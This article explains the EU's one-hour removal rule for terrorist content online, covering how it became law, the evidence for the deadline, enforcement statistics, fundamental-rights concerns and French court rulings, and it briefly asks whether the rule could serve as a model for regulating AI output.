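# The EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content online as a model for AI

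## What does the one-hour rule require, and how did it become law?

Regulation (EU) 2021/784 is a European Union law against terrorist propaganda and related material online. Its central provision, the one-hour rule, applies to companies that store material for their users and make it available to the public. When a national authority orders such a company to remove an item of terrorist content, the company must delete it, or block it throughout the EU, as soon as possible and within one hour of receiving the order. The rule has applied since 7 June 2022. It is relevant to AI regulation because AI systems can produce the same kinds of material on request, from attack instructions to recruitment videos. A regulator who wanted to stop such output quickly could draw on an existing rule with a fixed deadline, heavy fines and more than four years of practice. It is less clear whether the rule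 would suit AI, since its drafters had in mind files stored at a known web address.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a police unit finds a video on a file-sharing site that praises a bombing and urges viewers to repeat it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), the unit can order the site to remove it only if its government has named the unit a competent authority, a body with the power to issue removal orders. Governments may choose an administrative body, a law-enforcement agency or a court, so EU law does not require a judge to approve the order. If the authority has never sent the company an order before, it must explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours before sending the first one. It can skip this notice in justified emergencies, such as an imminent threat to someone's life or footage of an attack under way.

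The authority then fills in a standard form with the exact web address, the legal category, an explanation of why the video is terrorist content and instructions for appealing. Every company within the law's scope must maintain a contact point, and the authority sends the signed, time-stamped form there through a channel that records when it arrives. The hour runs from receipt, regardless of how long the video had already been online or when anyone first noticed it.

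The company can delete the video or merely block access to it in all member states, which leaves it visible elsewhere in the world. It must then tell the authority when it did so. Article 3 allows delay on two grounds. If the order contains manifest errors or too little information to act on, the company must ask for clarification, and the hour starts when the answer arrives. If an obstacle outside the company's control prevents it from complying, including a technical or operational one that it can objectively justify, the hour starts once the obstacle has gone. A company that disagrees with the authority's reading of the video must still comply within the hour and can contest the order afterwards.

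The hosting provider must also keep a copy of the removed content for six months, for use in appeals and criminal investigations, and tell the uploader about the removal. If the uploader asks, the provider must give the reasons for the removal or a copy of the order. The authority can forbid this disclosure for up to six weeks on grounds of public security, and can extend the ban by another six weeks.

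### The material and the services covered

The European Union defines terrorist content by reference to the offences in its 2017 directive on combating terrorism. The definition takes in material that:

- incites such offences, directly or indirectly (by glorifying attacks, for instance), and so creates a danger that someone will commit them;
- solicits people to commit or contribute to them;
- solicits people to take part in a terrorist group;
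- gives instruction in explosives, firearms, other weapons, hazardous substances or other methods, for the purpose of committing or contributing to a terrorist offence;
- threatens to commit such an offence.

Whether instructions count as terrorist content depends partly on their purpose, so a chemistry textbook does not qualify. The exemption in Article 1(3) also depends on purpose. It protects material that people publish for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism, and extends to polemical or controversial views in public debate. Someone has to assess the true purpose of each publication, and they cannot do this from the file alone. The same footage of a beheading may be terrorist content when a supporter posts it and reporting when a newspaper does.

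A hosting service provider, or host, is a company that stores information supplied by users at their request. The Regulation applies to hosts only insofar as they make that information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. It covers social networks and services for sharing video, images or audio, as well as file-sharing and cloud services when customers use them to publish. A closed group counts as public if the service admits every applicant automatically, but not if a person decides whom to admit. The Regulation does not, in principle, cover email, private messaging, or providers of cloud infrastructure or domain names. Much of this detail is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Albus points out in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed* that recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and that the courts have the last word on doubtful cases.

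A host in California or Dubai has the same duties as one in Berlin if it has a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users there. Such a host must also appoint a legal representative in a member state.

### Review, prevention and penalties

Many platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so authorities elsewhere will often send orders to hosts outside their jurisdiction. Article 4 of the EU Regulation covers these cross-border orders. A French order to a host in Dublin, for example, takes effect at once, and the Irish authority receives a copy. Within 72 hours, the Irish authority may check on its own initiative whether the order seriously or manifestly infringes the Regulation or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The host or the uploader can also force a check by filing a reasoned request within 48 hours, and the Irish authority must then decide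 within 72 hours. If it finds an infringement, the order loses its legal effect and the host must restore the item immediately, though the host may still enforce its own terms and conditions. These checks don't suspend the one-hour deadline, so a host that objects at the last permitted moment may wait five days for an answer while the item stays offline.

Hosts and uploaders can also challenge an order in court under Article 9, but only in the country whose authority issued it. The in-house complaint procedure in Article 10 covers only removals that a host makes under its own preventive measures, so it doesn't apply to orders. Hosts must answer these complaints within two weeks.

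Article 5 covers these preventive steps, which the Regulation calls specific measures. They become compulsory once the authority in the host's home country decides that the host is "exposed to terrorist content" and notifies it. The authority must base its decision on objective factors. The only example the Regulation gives is two or more final removal orders in the previous 12 months, but these do not trigger the duty automatically. An order is final if nobody appealed it in time or if it survived an appeal. An exposed host must adapt its terms and conditions and act to keep terrorist content off its service. It can choose how, for example by hiring moderators, installing detection software or letting users flag material. It must report on its choice within three months and every year after that. If the authority finds the measures inadequate, it can demand more, but the host still picks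 the method.

Member states set the penalties. Authorities must weigh the host's intent, past conduct, size and financial strength, and a minor lapse may bring only a formal warning. National law must provide for fines of up to 4 per cent of the preceding year's worldwide turnover for hosts that systematically or persistently miss the one-hour deadline.

### From advice to obligation

The one-hour limit began as advice. From 2015 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, worked with technology companies in a voluntary body called the EU Internet Forum. That year Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a unit to search for terrorist material and send hosts referrals, which are non-binding notices asking a host to check an item against its own terms of service. According to the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied its later proposal, companies removed 89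 per cent of the items that Europol referred in the last quarter of 2017 but only 61 per cent in the following quarter. Facebook, YouTube, Microsoft and Twitter removed nearly all the items referred to them. Most companies, large or small, did not remove items within an hour, and only 14 of the 33 companies that the Commission asked for data replied.

In March 2018 the Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that called for responses to referrals of terrorist content within one hour. This was stricter than the 24 hours in recent German legislation and the two hours that the British government wanted, according to Telecompaper's *European Commission calls for 1-hour takedown of terrorist content online* (2018). The heads of state and government called for legislation in June, and the Commission proposed a regulation on 12 September 2018.

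The proposal applied the one-hour deadline to removal orders, which are much stronger than referrals. A host would have to remove terrorist content "within one hour from receipt of the removal order", according to the draft text quoted by EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog. The draft already included the fine of up to 4 per cent of turnover, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *The proposed Regulation on preventing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2018) shows. The Commission based the draft on the EU's power to regulate the single market, although its subject was close to criminal law. Albus explains that this had a practical advantage, because Ireland can opt out of EU criminal-law measures and Denmark stands outside them automatically, whereas a single-market law binds both.

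Six months after the proposal, in March 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the shooting live on Facebook. The attack became the best-known example for the proposal's supporters. When the law passed, the Commission's vice-president Margaritis Schinas told journalists that it would stop footage of attacks like Christchurch from being used to "pollute screens and minds", according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law.

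The European Parliament took its first position on 17 April 2019, a month after the attack. Its amendments narrowed the stated aim. In the committee text of that month, the European Parliament (2019) replaced "preventing" with "tackling" in the title and limited the rules to public dissemination. The final law keeps both ideas but refers to "addressing" dissemination "to the public". The change of verb was relevant to the most disputed question in the negotiations, upload filters (programs that check each file as a user posts it), because a duty to prevent dissemination comes close to a duty to screen files.

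The European Commission's preferred option in 2018 would have required exposed hosts to use automated detection "where appropriate", both to catch copies of known material and to find new material. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, eventually agreed on a law that rules this out. Under Article 5(8), specific measures may not include an obligation to use automated tools or a general obligation to monitor what users store. Hosts may still filter voluntarily, provided that people oversee and verify the results.

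Lawmakers cut back referrals in a similar way. The draft set out how hosts should assess them, and *The European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, an analysis in eucrim, described this framework alongside the removal order. The adopted law mentions referrals only in a recital, as a voluntary tool that authorities may continue to use. It keeps the one-hour deadline but adds the words "as soon as possible and in any event", which make the hour an outer limit.

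Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on a common text after six rounds of closed negotiations, called trilogues. The Council adopted its position on 16 March 2021, Parliament approved the law on 28 April, and the presidents of both institutions signed it the next day. Hosts and governments then had until 7 June 2022 to prepare.

### Why one hour?

Recital 17 of the EU Regulation justifies the one-hour deadline in half a sentence, citing the speed at which terrorist content spreads across online services. The March 2018 recommendation relied on a stronger version of this argument, which eucrim's *Commission Recommendation on the Handling of illegal Internet Content* summarised as the view that most of the damage occurs in the first hour.

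The evidence for this is thin. In its impact assessment, the European Commission relied on a British government analysis of links to propaganda from Daesh (Islamic State). Supporters shared a third of all links within one hour of an item's release and three quarters within four hours. According to an annex, they shared the majority within two hours. These figures are good evidence for acting quickly, but they don't show why the limit should be one hour, and they support the two-hour limit that the British government wanted at least as well.

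The analysis also counted time from an item's release, while the legal hour starts when an order arrives. According to the same impact assessment, specialist police units might need hours or days to find an item. By then supporters have posted most of the links. Removal still helps because it makes every link to that copy useless, but how much it helps depends on when people click, which the link figures do not measure. The Commission did not test any other deadline. Its three policy options differed in the definition of terrorist content, the treatment of referrals and the use of automated detection, but all included the one-hour limit. The assessment therefore does not show how much a deadline of four or 24 hours would have increased exposure, or how far it would have reduced staffing needs and mistakes.

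The better argument in the impact assessment is about feasibility. When an authority issues a removal order, it has already examined the item and taken responsibility for calling it terrorist content. The host does not need to repeat that assessment, so its remaining task is largely technical. The Commission reasoned that this justified a particularly strict deadline. It did not apply the same reasoning to referrals, where the host has to judge the content itself.

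Removing content within an hour is a technical act, but someone must be on duty to do it. The Commission estimated that the requirement would take between half a post and four full-time posts per company, and counted it among the main costs of the law. That is a lot for a small business, and over 90 per cent of the roughly 10,500 hosts in Europe were small or medium-sized, nearly half of them with fewer than ten employees. The Commission still refused to exempt them, because terrorist groups were moving to such services as the large platforms became more hostile. Micro, small and unregistered companies received 7 per cent of Europol's referrals in 2015 and 68 per cent by 2018.

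## How has the rule been enforced, and do hosts meet the deadline?

National authorities have used the one-hour rule sparingly. In its evaluation of the Regulation, COM(2026) 643 of 26 November 2026, the European Commission counted more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). Over the same period, authorities sent almost 190,000 non-binding referrals, or about 56 for every order. Authorities send both through Europol's PERCI platform.

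### Fewer orders, more referrals

Enforcement began slowly. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against member states that were late in setting up the system, and the Dutch authority did not start work until April 2024, almost two years after the rule began to apply. The Commission also published its first implementation report more than eight months late, in February 2024, as the digital-rights network EDRi (2024) complained. In that report, the European Commission (2024) counted at least 349 removal orders from six member states by the end of 2023.

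Nearly all of the removal orders seem to date from the second half of 2023. Europol logged 329 orders on PERCI between July and December, so if that count is compatible with the overall total, authorities sent only about 20 in the first 13 months. The surge followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, as propaganda about it gave authorities a reason to use a power that most had barely tried.

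Europol's later figures appear in a Dutch government evaluation, *Evaluatie Uitvoeringswet verordening terroristische online inhoud* (2026). The last column is calculated from them.

| Period | Removal orders | Referrals | Referrals per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 329 | 6,623 | 20 |
| 2024 | 1,022 | 22,346 | 22 |
| 2025 | 681 | 45,734 | 67 |
| January–June 2026 | 372 | 47,841 | 129 |

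The running total of orders reached 2,032 by December 2025, but the annual number fell by a third that year while referrals doubled. The table is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's total. Europol had logged 2,404 orders by the end of June 2026, so reaching the Commission's figure of more than 3,400 by October would require about 1,000 orders in four months, after 372 in the previous six. Either authorities issued orders much faster over the summer or the two institutions count differently.

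Most authorities send a referral first and issue an order only if the host ignores it or the matter is urgent. A referral takes less time to prepare because nobody has to draw up a formal order. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, works this way. In 2024 it sent 482 orders and over 17,000 referrals, and hosts complied with 96 per cent of the orders and 87 per cent of the referrals. Referrals therefore removed far more content than orders did, although no law obliged the hosts to act. In 2025 the BKA sent 245 orders and nearly 30,000 referrals. (The *Evaluatie* assigns this second pair of figures to 2024, but they can hardly belong there, since all the EU's authorities together sent only 22,346 referrals that year.)

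The Netherlands is one of the few countries that send only removal orders, a policy its justice ministry chose when it set up the Authority for Online Terrorist and Child Sexual Abuse Material (ATKM). The ATKM sent about 150 orders in 2024 and 187 in 2025, a fifth of the EU total. Together with Germany, it accounted for more than three fifths of all orders in both years, so the European record largely reflects the practices of two authorities. Ireland, where Meta, TikTok and Google have their European bases, has mainly supervised how those companies respond to orders from other countries. The Irish police issued their first order in 2025.

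National totals of removal orders are a poor guide to how much terrorist content is online, or what kind. In 2025, 85 per cent of the ATKM's orders concerned far-right material and 15 per cent jihadist material. In the first half of 2026, the shares were 54 and 46 per cent. The ATKM attributes the 2025 figure partly to how easily its staff could find far-right material on the platforms they searched.

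### Do hosts remove content within the hour?

The best-known compliance figure does not show how often hosts meet the one-hour deadline. According to The Brussels Times, content came down in 92 per cent of cases after an order, on data up to April 2025. An item removed after three days would count the same as one removed after ten minutes. The figure also excludes orders from the following 18 months. The Commission's headline numbers do not include the share of removals made within the hour, and the German compliance rate of 96 per cent does not show how quickly hosts complied either.

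The English summary of the Dutch evaluation, WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), states that hosts complied with almost all of the roughly 330 orders of 2024 and 2025 within the deadline. The consultancy Ecorys carried out the evaluation between December 2025 and July 2026 for WODC, the justice ministry's research centre. The researchers interviewed 28 people from the ATKM, government bodies, EU institutions, foreign authorities, hosts, civil society and universities. They also took officials through fictitious cases step by step and compared Dutch practice with that of Germany, Ireland and Sweden.

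This is good evidence that the hosts that the ATKM deals with can meet the deadline, but it has weaknesses. The researchers took the finding from the ATKM's own annual report and gave no exact percentage. Until recently, the ATKM also overlooked delays of a few minutes, though it now applies the limit strictly. Only two of the large platforms that the researchers approached agreed to an interview.

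Practice elsewhere is looser. Practitioners told FRA, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, about delays ranging from 15 minutes to a couple of days. Some authorities tolerate a response within 24 hours, and some send orders in batches, so a host may have to deal with several items in the same hour. An authority that accepts removal the next day is in effect applying a longer deadline than the one in Article 3, and its hosts can still appear fully compliant in the statistics.

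Compliance rates also depend on who receives the orders. In Germany, many orders go to hosts that have already ignored a referral, whereas the ATKM sends orders to both willing and unwilling hosts. Large platforms such as TikTok, Discord and Telegram have set procedures and usually respond quickly. Europol told the Dutch researchers that big platforms sometimes remove an item before the order arrives. Smaller hosts have fewer staff and less legal knowledge, but some welcome a binding order because they then don't have to decide whether the content is illegal.

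The rule is hardest to enforce against hosts with no office or legal representative in the EU, which Dutch officials call "homeless". If such a host ignores its duty to appoint a representative, an authority may have no address to write to, and it can't collect a fine outside the EU. The Dutch and Swedish authorities have discussed how to reach these hosts but have not yet found a workable way to do so.

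### The delay before the hour begins

Even when a host removes content quickly, the content may have been online for days. The Regulation sets no time limit for the authority to issue a removal order, and the Dutch evaluators concluded that the main delay occurs at that stage.

ATKM staff search for material by hand during office hours, using lists of search terms, logos and symbols. The authority tried and failed to buy detection software, so it decided to develop its own. When staff find something new, at least two assessors must agree that it meets the legal definition and that removal is a justified limit on free expression. For familiar material, such as footage of the Christchurch attack, one assessor is enough.

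The ATKM then sends the web address to the police, who have 48 hours to check whether removal would disrupt an investigation. The ATKM treats silence as consent. If an assessor finishes with a video at ten on Monday morning and the police do not reply, the order goes out at ten on Wednesday and the host must act by eleven. The host's hour is then about 2 per cent of the time between the assessment and the removal, and an even smaller share of the total time the video was online. Some platforms also want orders through their own systems, so staff have to send the same order twice.

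In theory, the ATKM could issue removal orders within an hour in the fastest cases, which involve familiar material. It does not record how long each case takes, so the average is unknown. In 2025, its staff examined 1,400 cases and passed 800 on for assessment. They judged 460 to be terrorist content but sent only 187 orders, partly because hosts had already removed some of the material or another country's authority had acted first.

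These delays weaken the case for the one-hour limit but do not refute it. If most of the harm occurs soon after publication, as the Commission argued in 2018, a host that takes three hours instead of one adds little to a wait of two days. A tight limit matters more when the authority also acts quickly, for example when copies of a known video are spreading during an attack. However, the ATKM doesn't monitor livestreams, which the Dutch police handle under a separate EU crisis procedure.

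Hosts bear staffing costs even when they receive few orders. One platform told the Dutch researchers that it keeps staff available in several time zones to answer at any hour, though it had received only a handful of orders from EU countries, nearly all during office hours. It wanted the EU to reconsider the deadline, or at least consider what time an authority sends an order. This is the view of one company that would benefit from lighter duties, but it fits the rest of the Dutch record, in which an authority that works office hours requires hosts to be on call all night.

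### Exposure decisions and penalties

Authorities in Ireland and Germany have issued exposure decisions, which oblige a host to take specific measures against terrorist content. The Swedish authority has issued one against the music-streaming service Spotify. The Dutch authority, the ATKM, has issued none, although it supervises Snapchat, Reddit and Discord, which have their European base or legal representative in the Netherlands.

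The ATKM gave the evaluators several reasons. The EU has no common procedure, and the Irish and German ones differ so much that the ATKM is waiting for a European working group to align them. It also has too few lawyers. A Dutch addition to the law would make it settle disputes between users and hosts over measures it had itself initiated, which would put it in an awkward position.

The more basic difficulty is that the Regulation requires a host to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result, so an authority struggles to prove that the effort was inadequate. WODC still regards the unused power as a missed opportunity, because it could change how a host works, whereas an order removes only the material it identifies.

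The ATKM has never penalised a host for missing the deadline, and it published its scale of penalties only in June 2026. A single failure to carry out an order can bring a fine of up to €5,500. The ATKM can also set a penalty payment of €20,000, which a host owes if it continues to disobey. Only systematic or persistent failure exposes a host to a fine of €1.1 million or 4 per cent of annual turnover. The two stock-market-listed hosts under Dutch supervision had a combined turnover of about €5 billion in 2025, so their maximum fines would total around €200 million.

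In Germany a separate body, the Federal Network Agency, imposes the sanctions. It told the Dutch researchers that nobody had objected to any sanction it had imposed so far. In the Netherlands, at least, actual fines have played no part in the compliance rate. Hosts may comply because they fear a fine, because removing a single item is easy, or because their own terms of service already ban the material. The available figures do not distinguish between these reasons.

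### Has the rule reduced terrorist content?

In 2024 the Commission took the early orders as proof that the new tools were "successful in ensuring the swift removal of terrorist content". The Dutch evaluators agreed that orders work on the specific items they cover, but could not say whether the law had reduced terrorist content overall, because nobody had measured how much there was beforehand.

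The number of orders is a poor measure even of the amount of material removed, because one order can cover several items. The ATKM's 2024 orders led hosts to remove or block about 80 channels and many more individual posts and images. A removal count also does not show how many people watched or downloaded a video before it disappeared. To estimate the views that an order prevented, a researcher would need the time of publication, the time of removal and the audience in between. The ATKM does not systematically record even its own part of that interval.

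Removed material often comes back. ATKM staff regularly find recycled livestreams, manifestos and tributes to well-known attackers. Supporters add a logo, blur part of the picture or use AI to put the old material into a new format. The ATKM doesn't count how much of the material it finds is recycled, so the rate of return is unknown. If a host blocks an item only in the EU, users can get round the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Other material moves to small platforms with little moderation or to private and encrypted channels outside the Regulation's scope.

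The outside study that the Commission ordered for its evaluation had a broader remit. ICCT's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784 addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online* says the study covered all 27 member states and was also meant to determine what the Regulation had contributed to public security. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, worked on it with Ecorys, so the European and Dutch assessments are not fully independent. The study period ended in December 2024, and authorities sent more than three quarters of the referrals that Europol had logged by mid-2026 after that date.

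It would be even harder to show whether the Regulation affects violence. Attacks are rare and have many causes, and the Regulation began to apply throughout the EU on the same day, so there was no member state outside it to use for comparison. The Dutch evaluators thought it plausible that the law makes some kinds of terrorist content less visible, but they could not connect it to any measurable improvement in national security.

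## What does the rule do to freedom of expression and other rights?

The main objection to the one-hour rule is that it can take lawful speech offline before anyone outside the issuing authority has judged it. The fullest evidence on this comes from FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), which the Commission requested for its evaluation of the Regulation. Between July 2024 and January 2025, the agency's staff interviewed 62 people: officials who apply the law, employees of hosts, and experts from universities and civil society. The sample is not representative. Some of the most relevant hosts refused to take part, and hardly any interviewees had experience with penalties or appeals. The interviews are good evidence of how officials and hosts work and what worries them, but they cannot show how often lawful material is removed.

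In 2018, before the law was adopted, three UN special rapporteurs, who are independent human rights experts, warned that the draft would cover content that was not criminal. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also identified risks in a 2019 legal opinion that the European Parliament had requested. Lawmakers then tied the definition of terrorist content more closely to EU criminal law and added safeguards, so much of the present dispute is about whether those safeguards work.

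### How a mistaken order could go unchecked

The definition's reference to glorification causes the most trouble, because whether a post glorifies an attack depends largely on what its author meant. A criminal court can hear evidence and a defence on intent, but an official deciding on a removal order works quickly and without those procedures. Most of the officials who spoke to FRA wanted a clearer definition. Some said their national law had no concept of glorification and they would not be sure how to apply it. A minority found the text clear enough, and a few of them liked its breadth because it left room for national circumstances.

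Officials reply that they order removal only in clear cases, and that the vague definition makes them more careful. They generally treat propaganda from listed groups such as Daesh or al-Qaeda as terrorist content without much further analysis, and they avoid educational sites they know. One official recalled a video that would clearly have qualified as terrorist content if a university had not posted it for teaching. In some countries, authorities can also consult a media regulator before they act. This account is plausible, especially as most authorities have more obvious propaganda than they can handle, but it comes from the officials themselves. Their restraint also depends partly on habit and limited staff, so an authority with more staff or different priorities could apply the same definition much more widely.

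Most governments chose police forces, intelligence services, prosecutors or regulators to issue removal orders. Courts help to assess content or issue orders in only a few countries, including Denmark, Malta and Slovenia. FRA considers an independent judicial body best placed to make these decisions. Some countries partly compensate by having a second authority approve each order, but this helps only if that authority has the expertise, independence and access to the file that it needs to disagree.

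A host can't refuse a mistaken order on the ground that the post is lawful. Small hosts, and those without human rights specialists, are likely to defer to the authority anyway. One host that had not yet received an order told researchers it would tend to trust the authorities, as it did with government requests in general. Another always removes the material before reviewing it. Some large hosts try to assess the post within the hour and often ask for an explanation when it doesn't look like terrorist content, but they usually have to remove it before they get an answer.

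The penalties also push hosts towards removal. A host that persistently delays can be fined up to 4 per cent of its turnover, but it faces no comparable penalty for removing a lawful post on a mistaken order. The mistake is the authority's, since the law requires the host to comply. The host's incentives still matter because it is often the only other party that sees the post before it comes down.

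Interviewees from all three groups accepted the need for speed when footage of an attack or an attacker's manifesto is spreading. Some doubted that all other terrorist content is as urgent. The Regulation sets the same one-hour limit for a live attack video as for an old post praising a bomber, although a mistake is probably much more likely with the post.

### Pressure without an order

Authorities report far more material through referrals than through orders, and the Regulation's safeguards do not apply to referrals. An authority does not have to explain in a referral why the material is terrorist content. No second country checks the referral, and the Regulation gives the uploader no right to be told about the removal or to have the post restored. Governments do not have to publish how many referrals they send.

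Hosts can in principle reject a referral, but several interviewees, including officials, told FRA that hosts had become more responsive since the Regulation gave authorities a binding alternative. One official said the law's purpose was to get hosts used to removing content on a referral, so that nobody needs an order. An expert from outside government called the arrangement voluntary cooperation with a "big stick" in the background. Council of Europe guidelines advise public authorities against putting pressure on online services by non-legal means.

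Half of the interviewees from hosts preferred referrals, mainly because they are familiar and less formal. A referral also gives the host time to look at the post, which an order does not. This advantage disappears if the host expects an order to follow and removes the post without checking it. No published figures show how often that happens.

A host may also remove more than it needs to so as to avoid an exposure decision, which would bring new duties. Authorities set very different thresholds for these decisions. Germany designated the music service SoundCloud after two orders. By the time Ireland designated the large platforms in late 2024, Instagram had received 23 orders, Facebook 33, X 43 and TikTok 191. A small host can't easily tell how many orders will lead to a decision.

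Critics expect many designated hosts to scan everything users post because the hosts may see no other way to satisfy the regulator, even though authorities are not allowed to require it. That would affect users' privacy as well as their freedom of expression. Some officials disagreed, arguing that hosts have a commercial reason not to remove their users' lawful posts. Others admitted that they lacked the training to judge how the measures affect fundamental rights, and some said their national law did not give them that task.

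### Uneven effects

By March 2025, about 84 per cent of the orders on Europol's PERCI platform concerned jihadist material and 13 per cent right-wing extremist material. Most of the later Dutch orders concerned far-right material, which shows that this imbalance is not inevitable. FRA gives several reasons for it. Authorities rely on international lists of terrorist groups, which contain few right-wing organisations. Right-wing extremists often use memes and irony, and officials find it hard to prove that such posts are terrorist. Some officials also wrongly believed that the Regulation covered only jihadist material.

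The greater threat from jihadists explains part of the difference. They carried out 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks that Europol counted in the EU in 2024, and these were the deadliest. The jihadist share of removal orders is still about twice the jihadist share of attacks, although neither figure measures how much material of each kind is online. If authorities are missing right-wing propaganda, the rule is less effective and less even-handed.

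The focus on jihadism also means that mistakes are likely to affect Muslims and Arabic speakers more than others. Arabic has many dialects, and the meaning of a phrase can depend on context that a translation tool misses. Officials said that some posts required them to consult experts on Islam or interpret references to the Qur'an. Several interviewees said that orders rose after 7 October 2023 and mostly targeted pro-Palestinian content. EDRi, a digital-rights network, noted in *French Administrative Supreme Court illegitimately buries the debate over internet censorship law* (2025) that German authorities had issued 249 of the first 349 orders in the EU after the attack, and suggested that some governments might be using the law to suppress political speech. The number is consistent with that suspicion, but also with a sharp increase in Hamas propaganda. Someone outside the authorities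 would have to read the orders and the posts to tell the two apart, and the public reports contain neither.

Some experts also described people who avoid political subjects for fear of losing their accounts or attracting police attention. FRA acknowledges that this chilling effect is hard to measure. Most of the examples concern the platforms' own moderation, so it is not clear how much the Regulation adds to the effect.

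### Which over-removals are documented?

There is good evidence that hosts remove lawful material when they look for terrorist content. An independent review for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found that the company had removed too much Arabic content during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta had also blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, hiding posts about one of Islam's holiest sites, because the name resembled that of a listed terrorist group. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, reversed its decisions to remove drill rap that London's Metropolitan Police had referred to it. The board found too little evidence that the music contained a credible threat. Researchers on terrorism and people documenting war crimes have also lost material.

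None of these cases arose from an order under the Regulation. They show that automated tools, hurried moderators and police referrals can all lead to mistakes, and the Regulation encourages hosts to rely on automated tools and authorities to continue making referrals. But the claim that the one-hour rule itself causes over-removal is still based mainly on the incentives it creates. One host told FRA that legitimate content may come down "in rare cases", and large hosts reported orders that they found puzzling, but the study does not identify a lawful post that an order removed.

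This absence of cases is weak evidence that the orders were correct. Outsiders cannot check a post once it has been removed, and the authority's annual report does not describe it. Mistakes would mostly come to light through complaints and appeals, which have hardly been tested.

### Why nobody appeals

FRA searched in all 27 member states and found no case by the end of 2024 of a host or uploader challenging a removal order in court. Officials take this as a sign that the orders were justified, since a propagandist is unlikely to sue. Many of the orders probably were justified, but uploaders who are not propagandists would also have good reasons not to go to court.

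Before appealing a removal, an uploader has to learn what happened. Some hosts only replace the post with a label, so the uploader has to ask for the reasons. Authorities can also keep an order secret for a time. Most interviewees said that authorities rarely used this power, but some described it as regular practice. Early orders sometimes lacked information about where to appeal, which Europol has since corrected in the PERCI template.

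To challenge a removal order, the uploader must go to court in the country that issued it, which may mean hiring a lawyer abroad and arguing in a foreign language. By the time the court decides, restoring a livestream or a comment on an election is of little use. The host could sue instead, but it has little to gain from a dispute with an authority over one user's post.

Review of foreign removal orders by the host's home country was meant to be a quicker safeguard, but it is optional unless someone requests it. Some authorities check every order anyway, while others trust their colleagues abroad. One official admitted to not always opening the file. None of the officials who had taken part in such checks knew of an order that a second country had overturned. One expert outside government said this leaves a gap in responsibility, because authorities expect the platform to scrutinize orders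 while the platform defers to the authorities.

### The French court cases

French courts have considered these weaknesses three times, with different results. In 2020 the French parliament passed the Avia law against online hate. An administrative authority could already ask hosts to remove terrorist material and images of child sexual abuse, and could have internet providers block the material if the host did not act within 24 hours. The new law shortened the period to one hour and set a penalty of a year in prison and a €250,000 fine for hosts that did not comply.

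France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, struck down France's one-hour removal duty before it could take effect, in *Décision n° 2020-801 DC du 18 juin 2020*. It held that a combination of features made the restriction on free expression disproportionate. The administration alone decided what was illegal, and the material did not have to be manifestly so. An appeal did not suspend the removal request, and an hour was too short to get a ruling from a judge. A host that waited for a ruling risked the full criminal penalty.

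The same decision struck down a separate duty for large platforms to remove hateful or sexual content within 24 hours of a user's complaint. Here the court did rely on over-removal, finding that the law was bound to encourage platforms to delete whatever users reported, lawful or not. That argument applies less directly to the one-hour duty, because a platform acting on an official order does not have to decide what is illegal.

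In *Avia Law* (2020), La Quadrature du Net welcomed the ruling as a rejection of censorship without a judge. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, compared the court's objections with the draft EU Regulation and thought a court would probably annul the Regulation too.

Two years later, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2022-841 DC du 13 août 2022* (2022) upheld the French law that applies the Regulation. The new law had the same criminal penalties, and again an administrative body issued the orders and an appeal did not suspend them. The court gave these reasons for accepting it:

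- The Regulation defines terrorist content precisely and exempts journalism, research, art and controversial opinion.
- Each order must explain why the material is terrorist content.
- An independent expert at Arcom, the French media regulator, receives every order and can take a doubtful one to court.
- A court must rule on a challenge within 72 hours, and the host keeps a copy so that it can restore the post.
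- A host commits no offence while an obstacle outside its control, or a serious error in the order, prevents it from complying.

The court's powers were also narrower this time. It could not normally review what an EU regulation requires, only the choices that the Regulation left to France, such as the issuing authority, the form of the appeal and the penalties. The one-hour limit was not one of those choices, so the decision doesn't show that the court had changed its mind about it. The court accepted a fast ruling after removal as a sufficient safeguard, although a ruling that can take up to 72 hours comes too late to prevent a wrongful removal.

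The third case challenged the Regulation directly. La Quadrature du Net (2023), EDRi, Access Now, Article 19, Wikimedia France and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree that put the system into practice. They hoped the court would refer the Regulation to the Court of Justice of the EU, the only court that can declare an EU law invalid.

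In *N° 478441* (16 June 2025), the Conseil d'État rejected all of the challengers' arguments. It accepted that the deadline makes it practically impossible to obtain a suspension before removal, but held that this was not disproportionate in itself, because terrorist content poses an immediate risk and the Regulation guarantees an effective remedy afterwards. It also held that the authority did not have to be independent of the government and that EU law did not require every appeal to suspend the decision. The court saw no serious doubt about the Regulation's validity, so it refused to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice.

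This reasoning is legally coherent, but it relies heavily on a remedy that nobody was known to have used. The Conseil d'État also pointed to the 12 hours' notice that a host receives before its first order, but that notice does not identify the post, so the host cannot review it in advance. The European Court of Human Rights has been more sceptical of late review. FRA notes that the court has warned in freedom of expression cases that judicial review may not prevent abuse if it takes place only afterwards and on request. EDRi objected that the French judges had decided a question that belonged to the Court of Justice, and the organisations said they would look for another case to bring before that court.

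### A challenge before removal

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights proposes giving hosts an effective way to challenge a removal order before they remove the post, if they have a "duly justified concern" that it is not terrorist content. French judges agreed in 2020 and 2025 that an hour is too short to get a court ruling, a problem this change would address.

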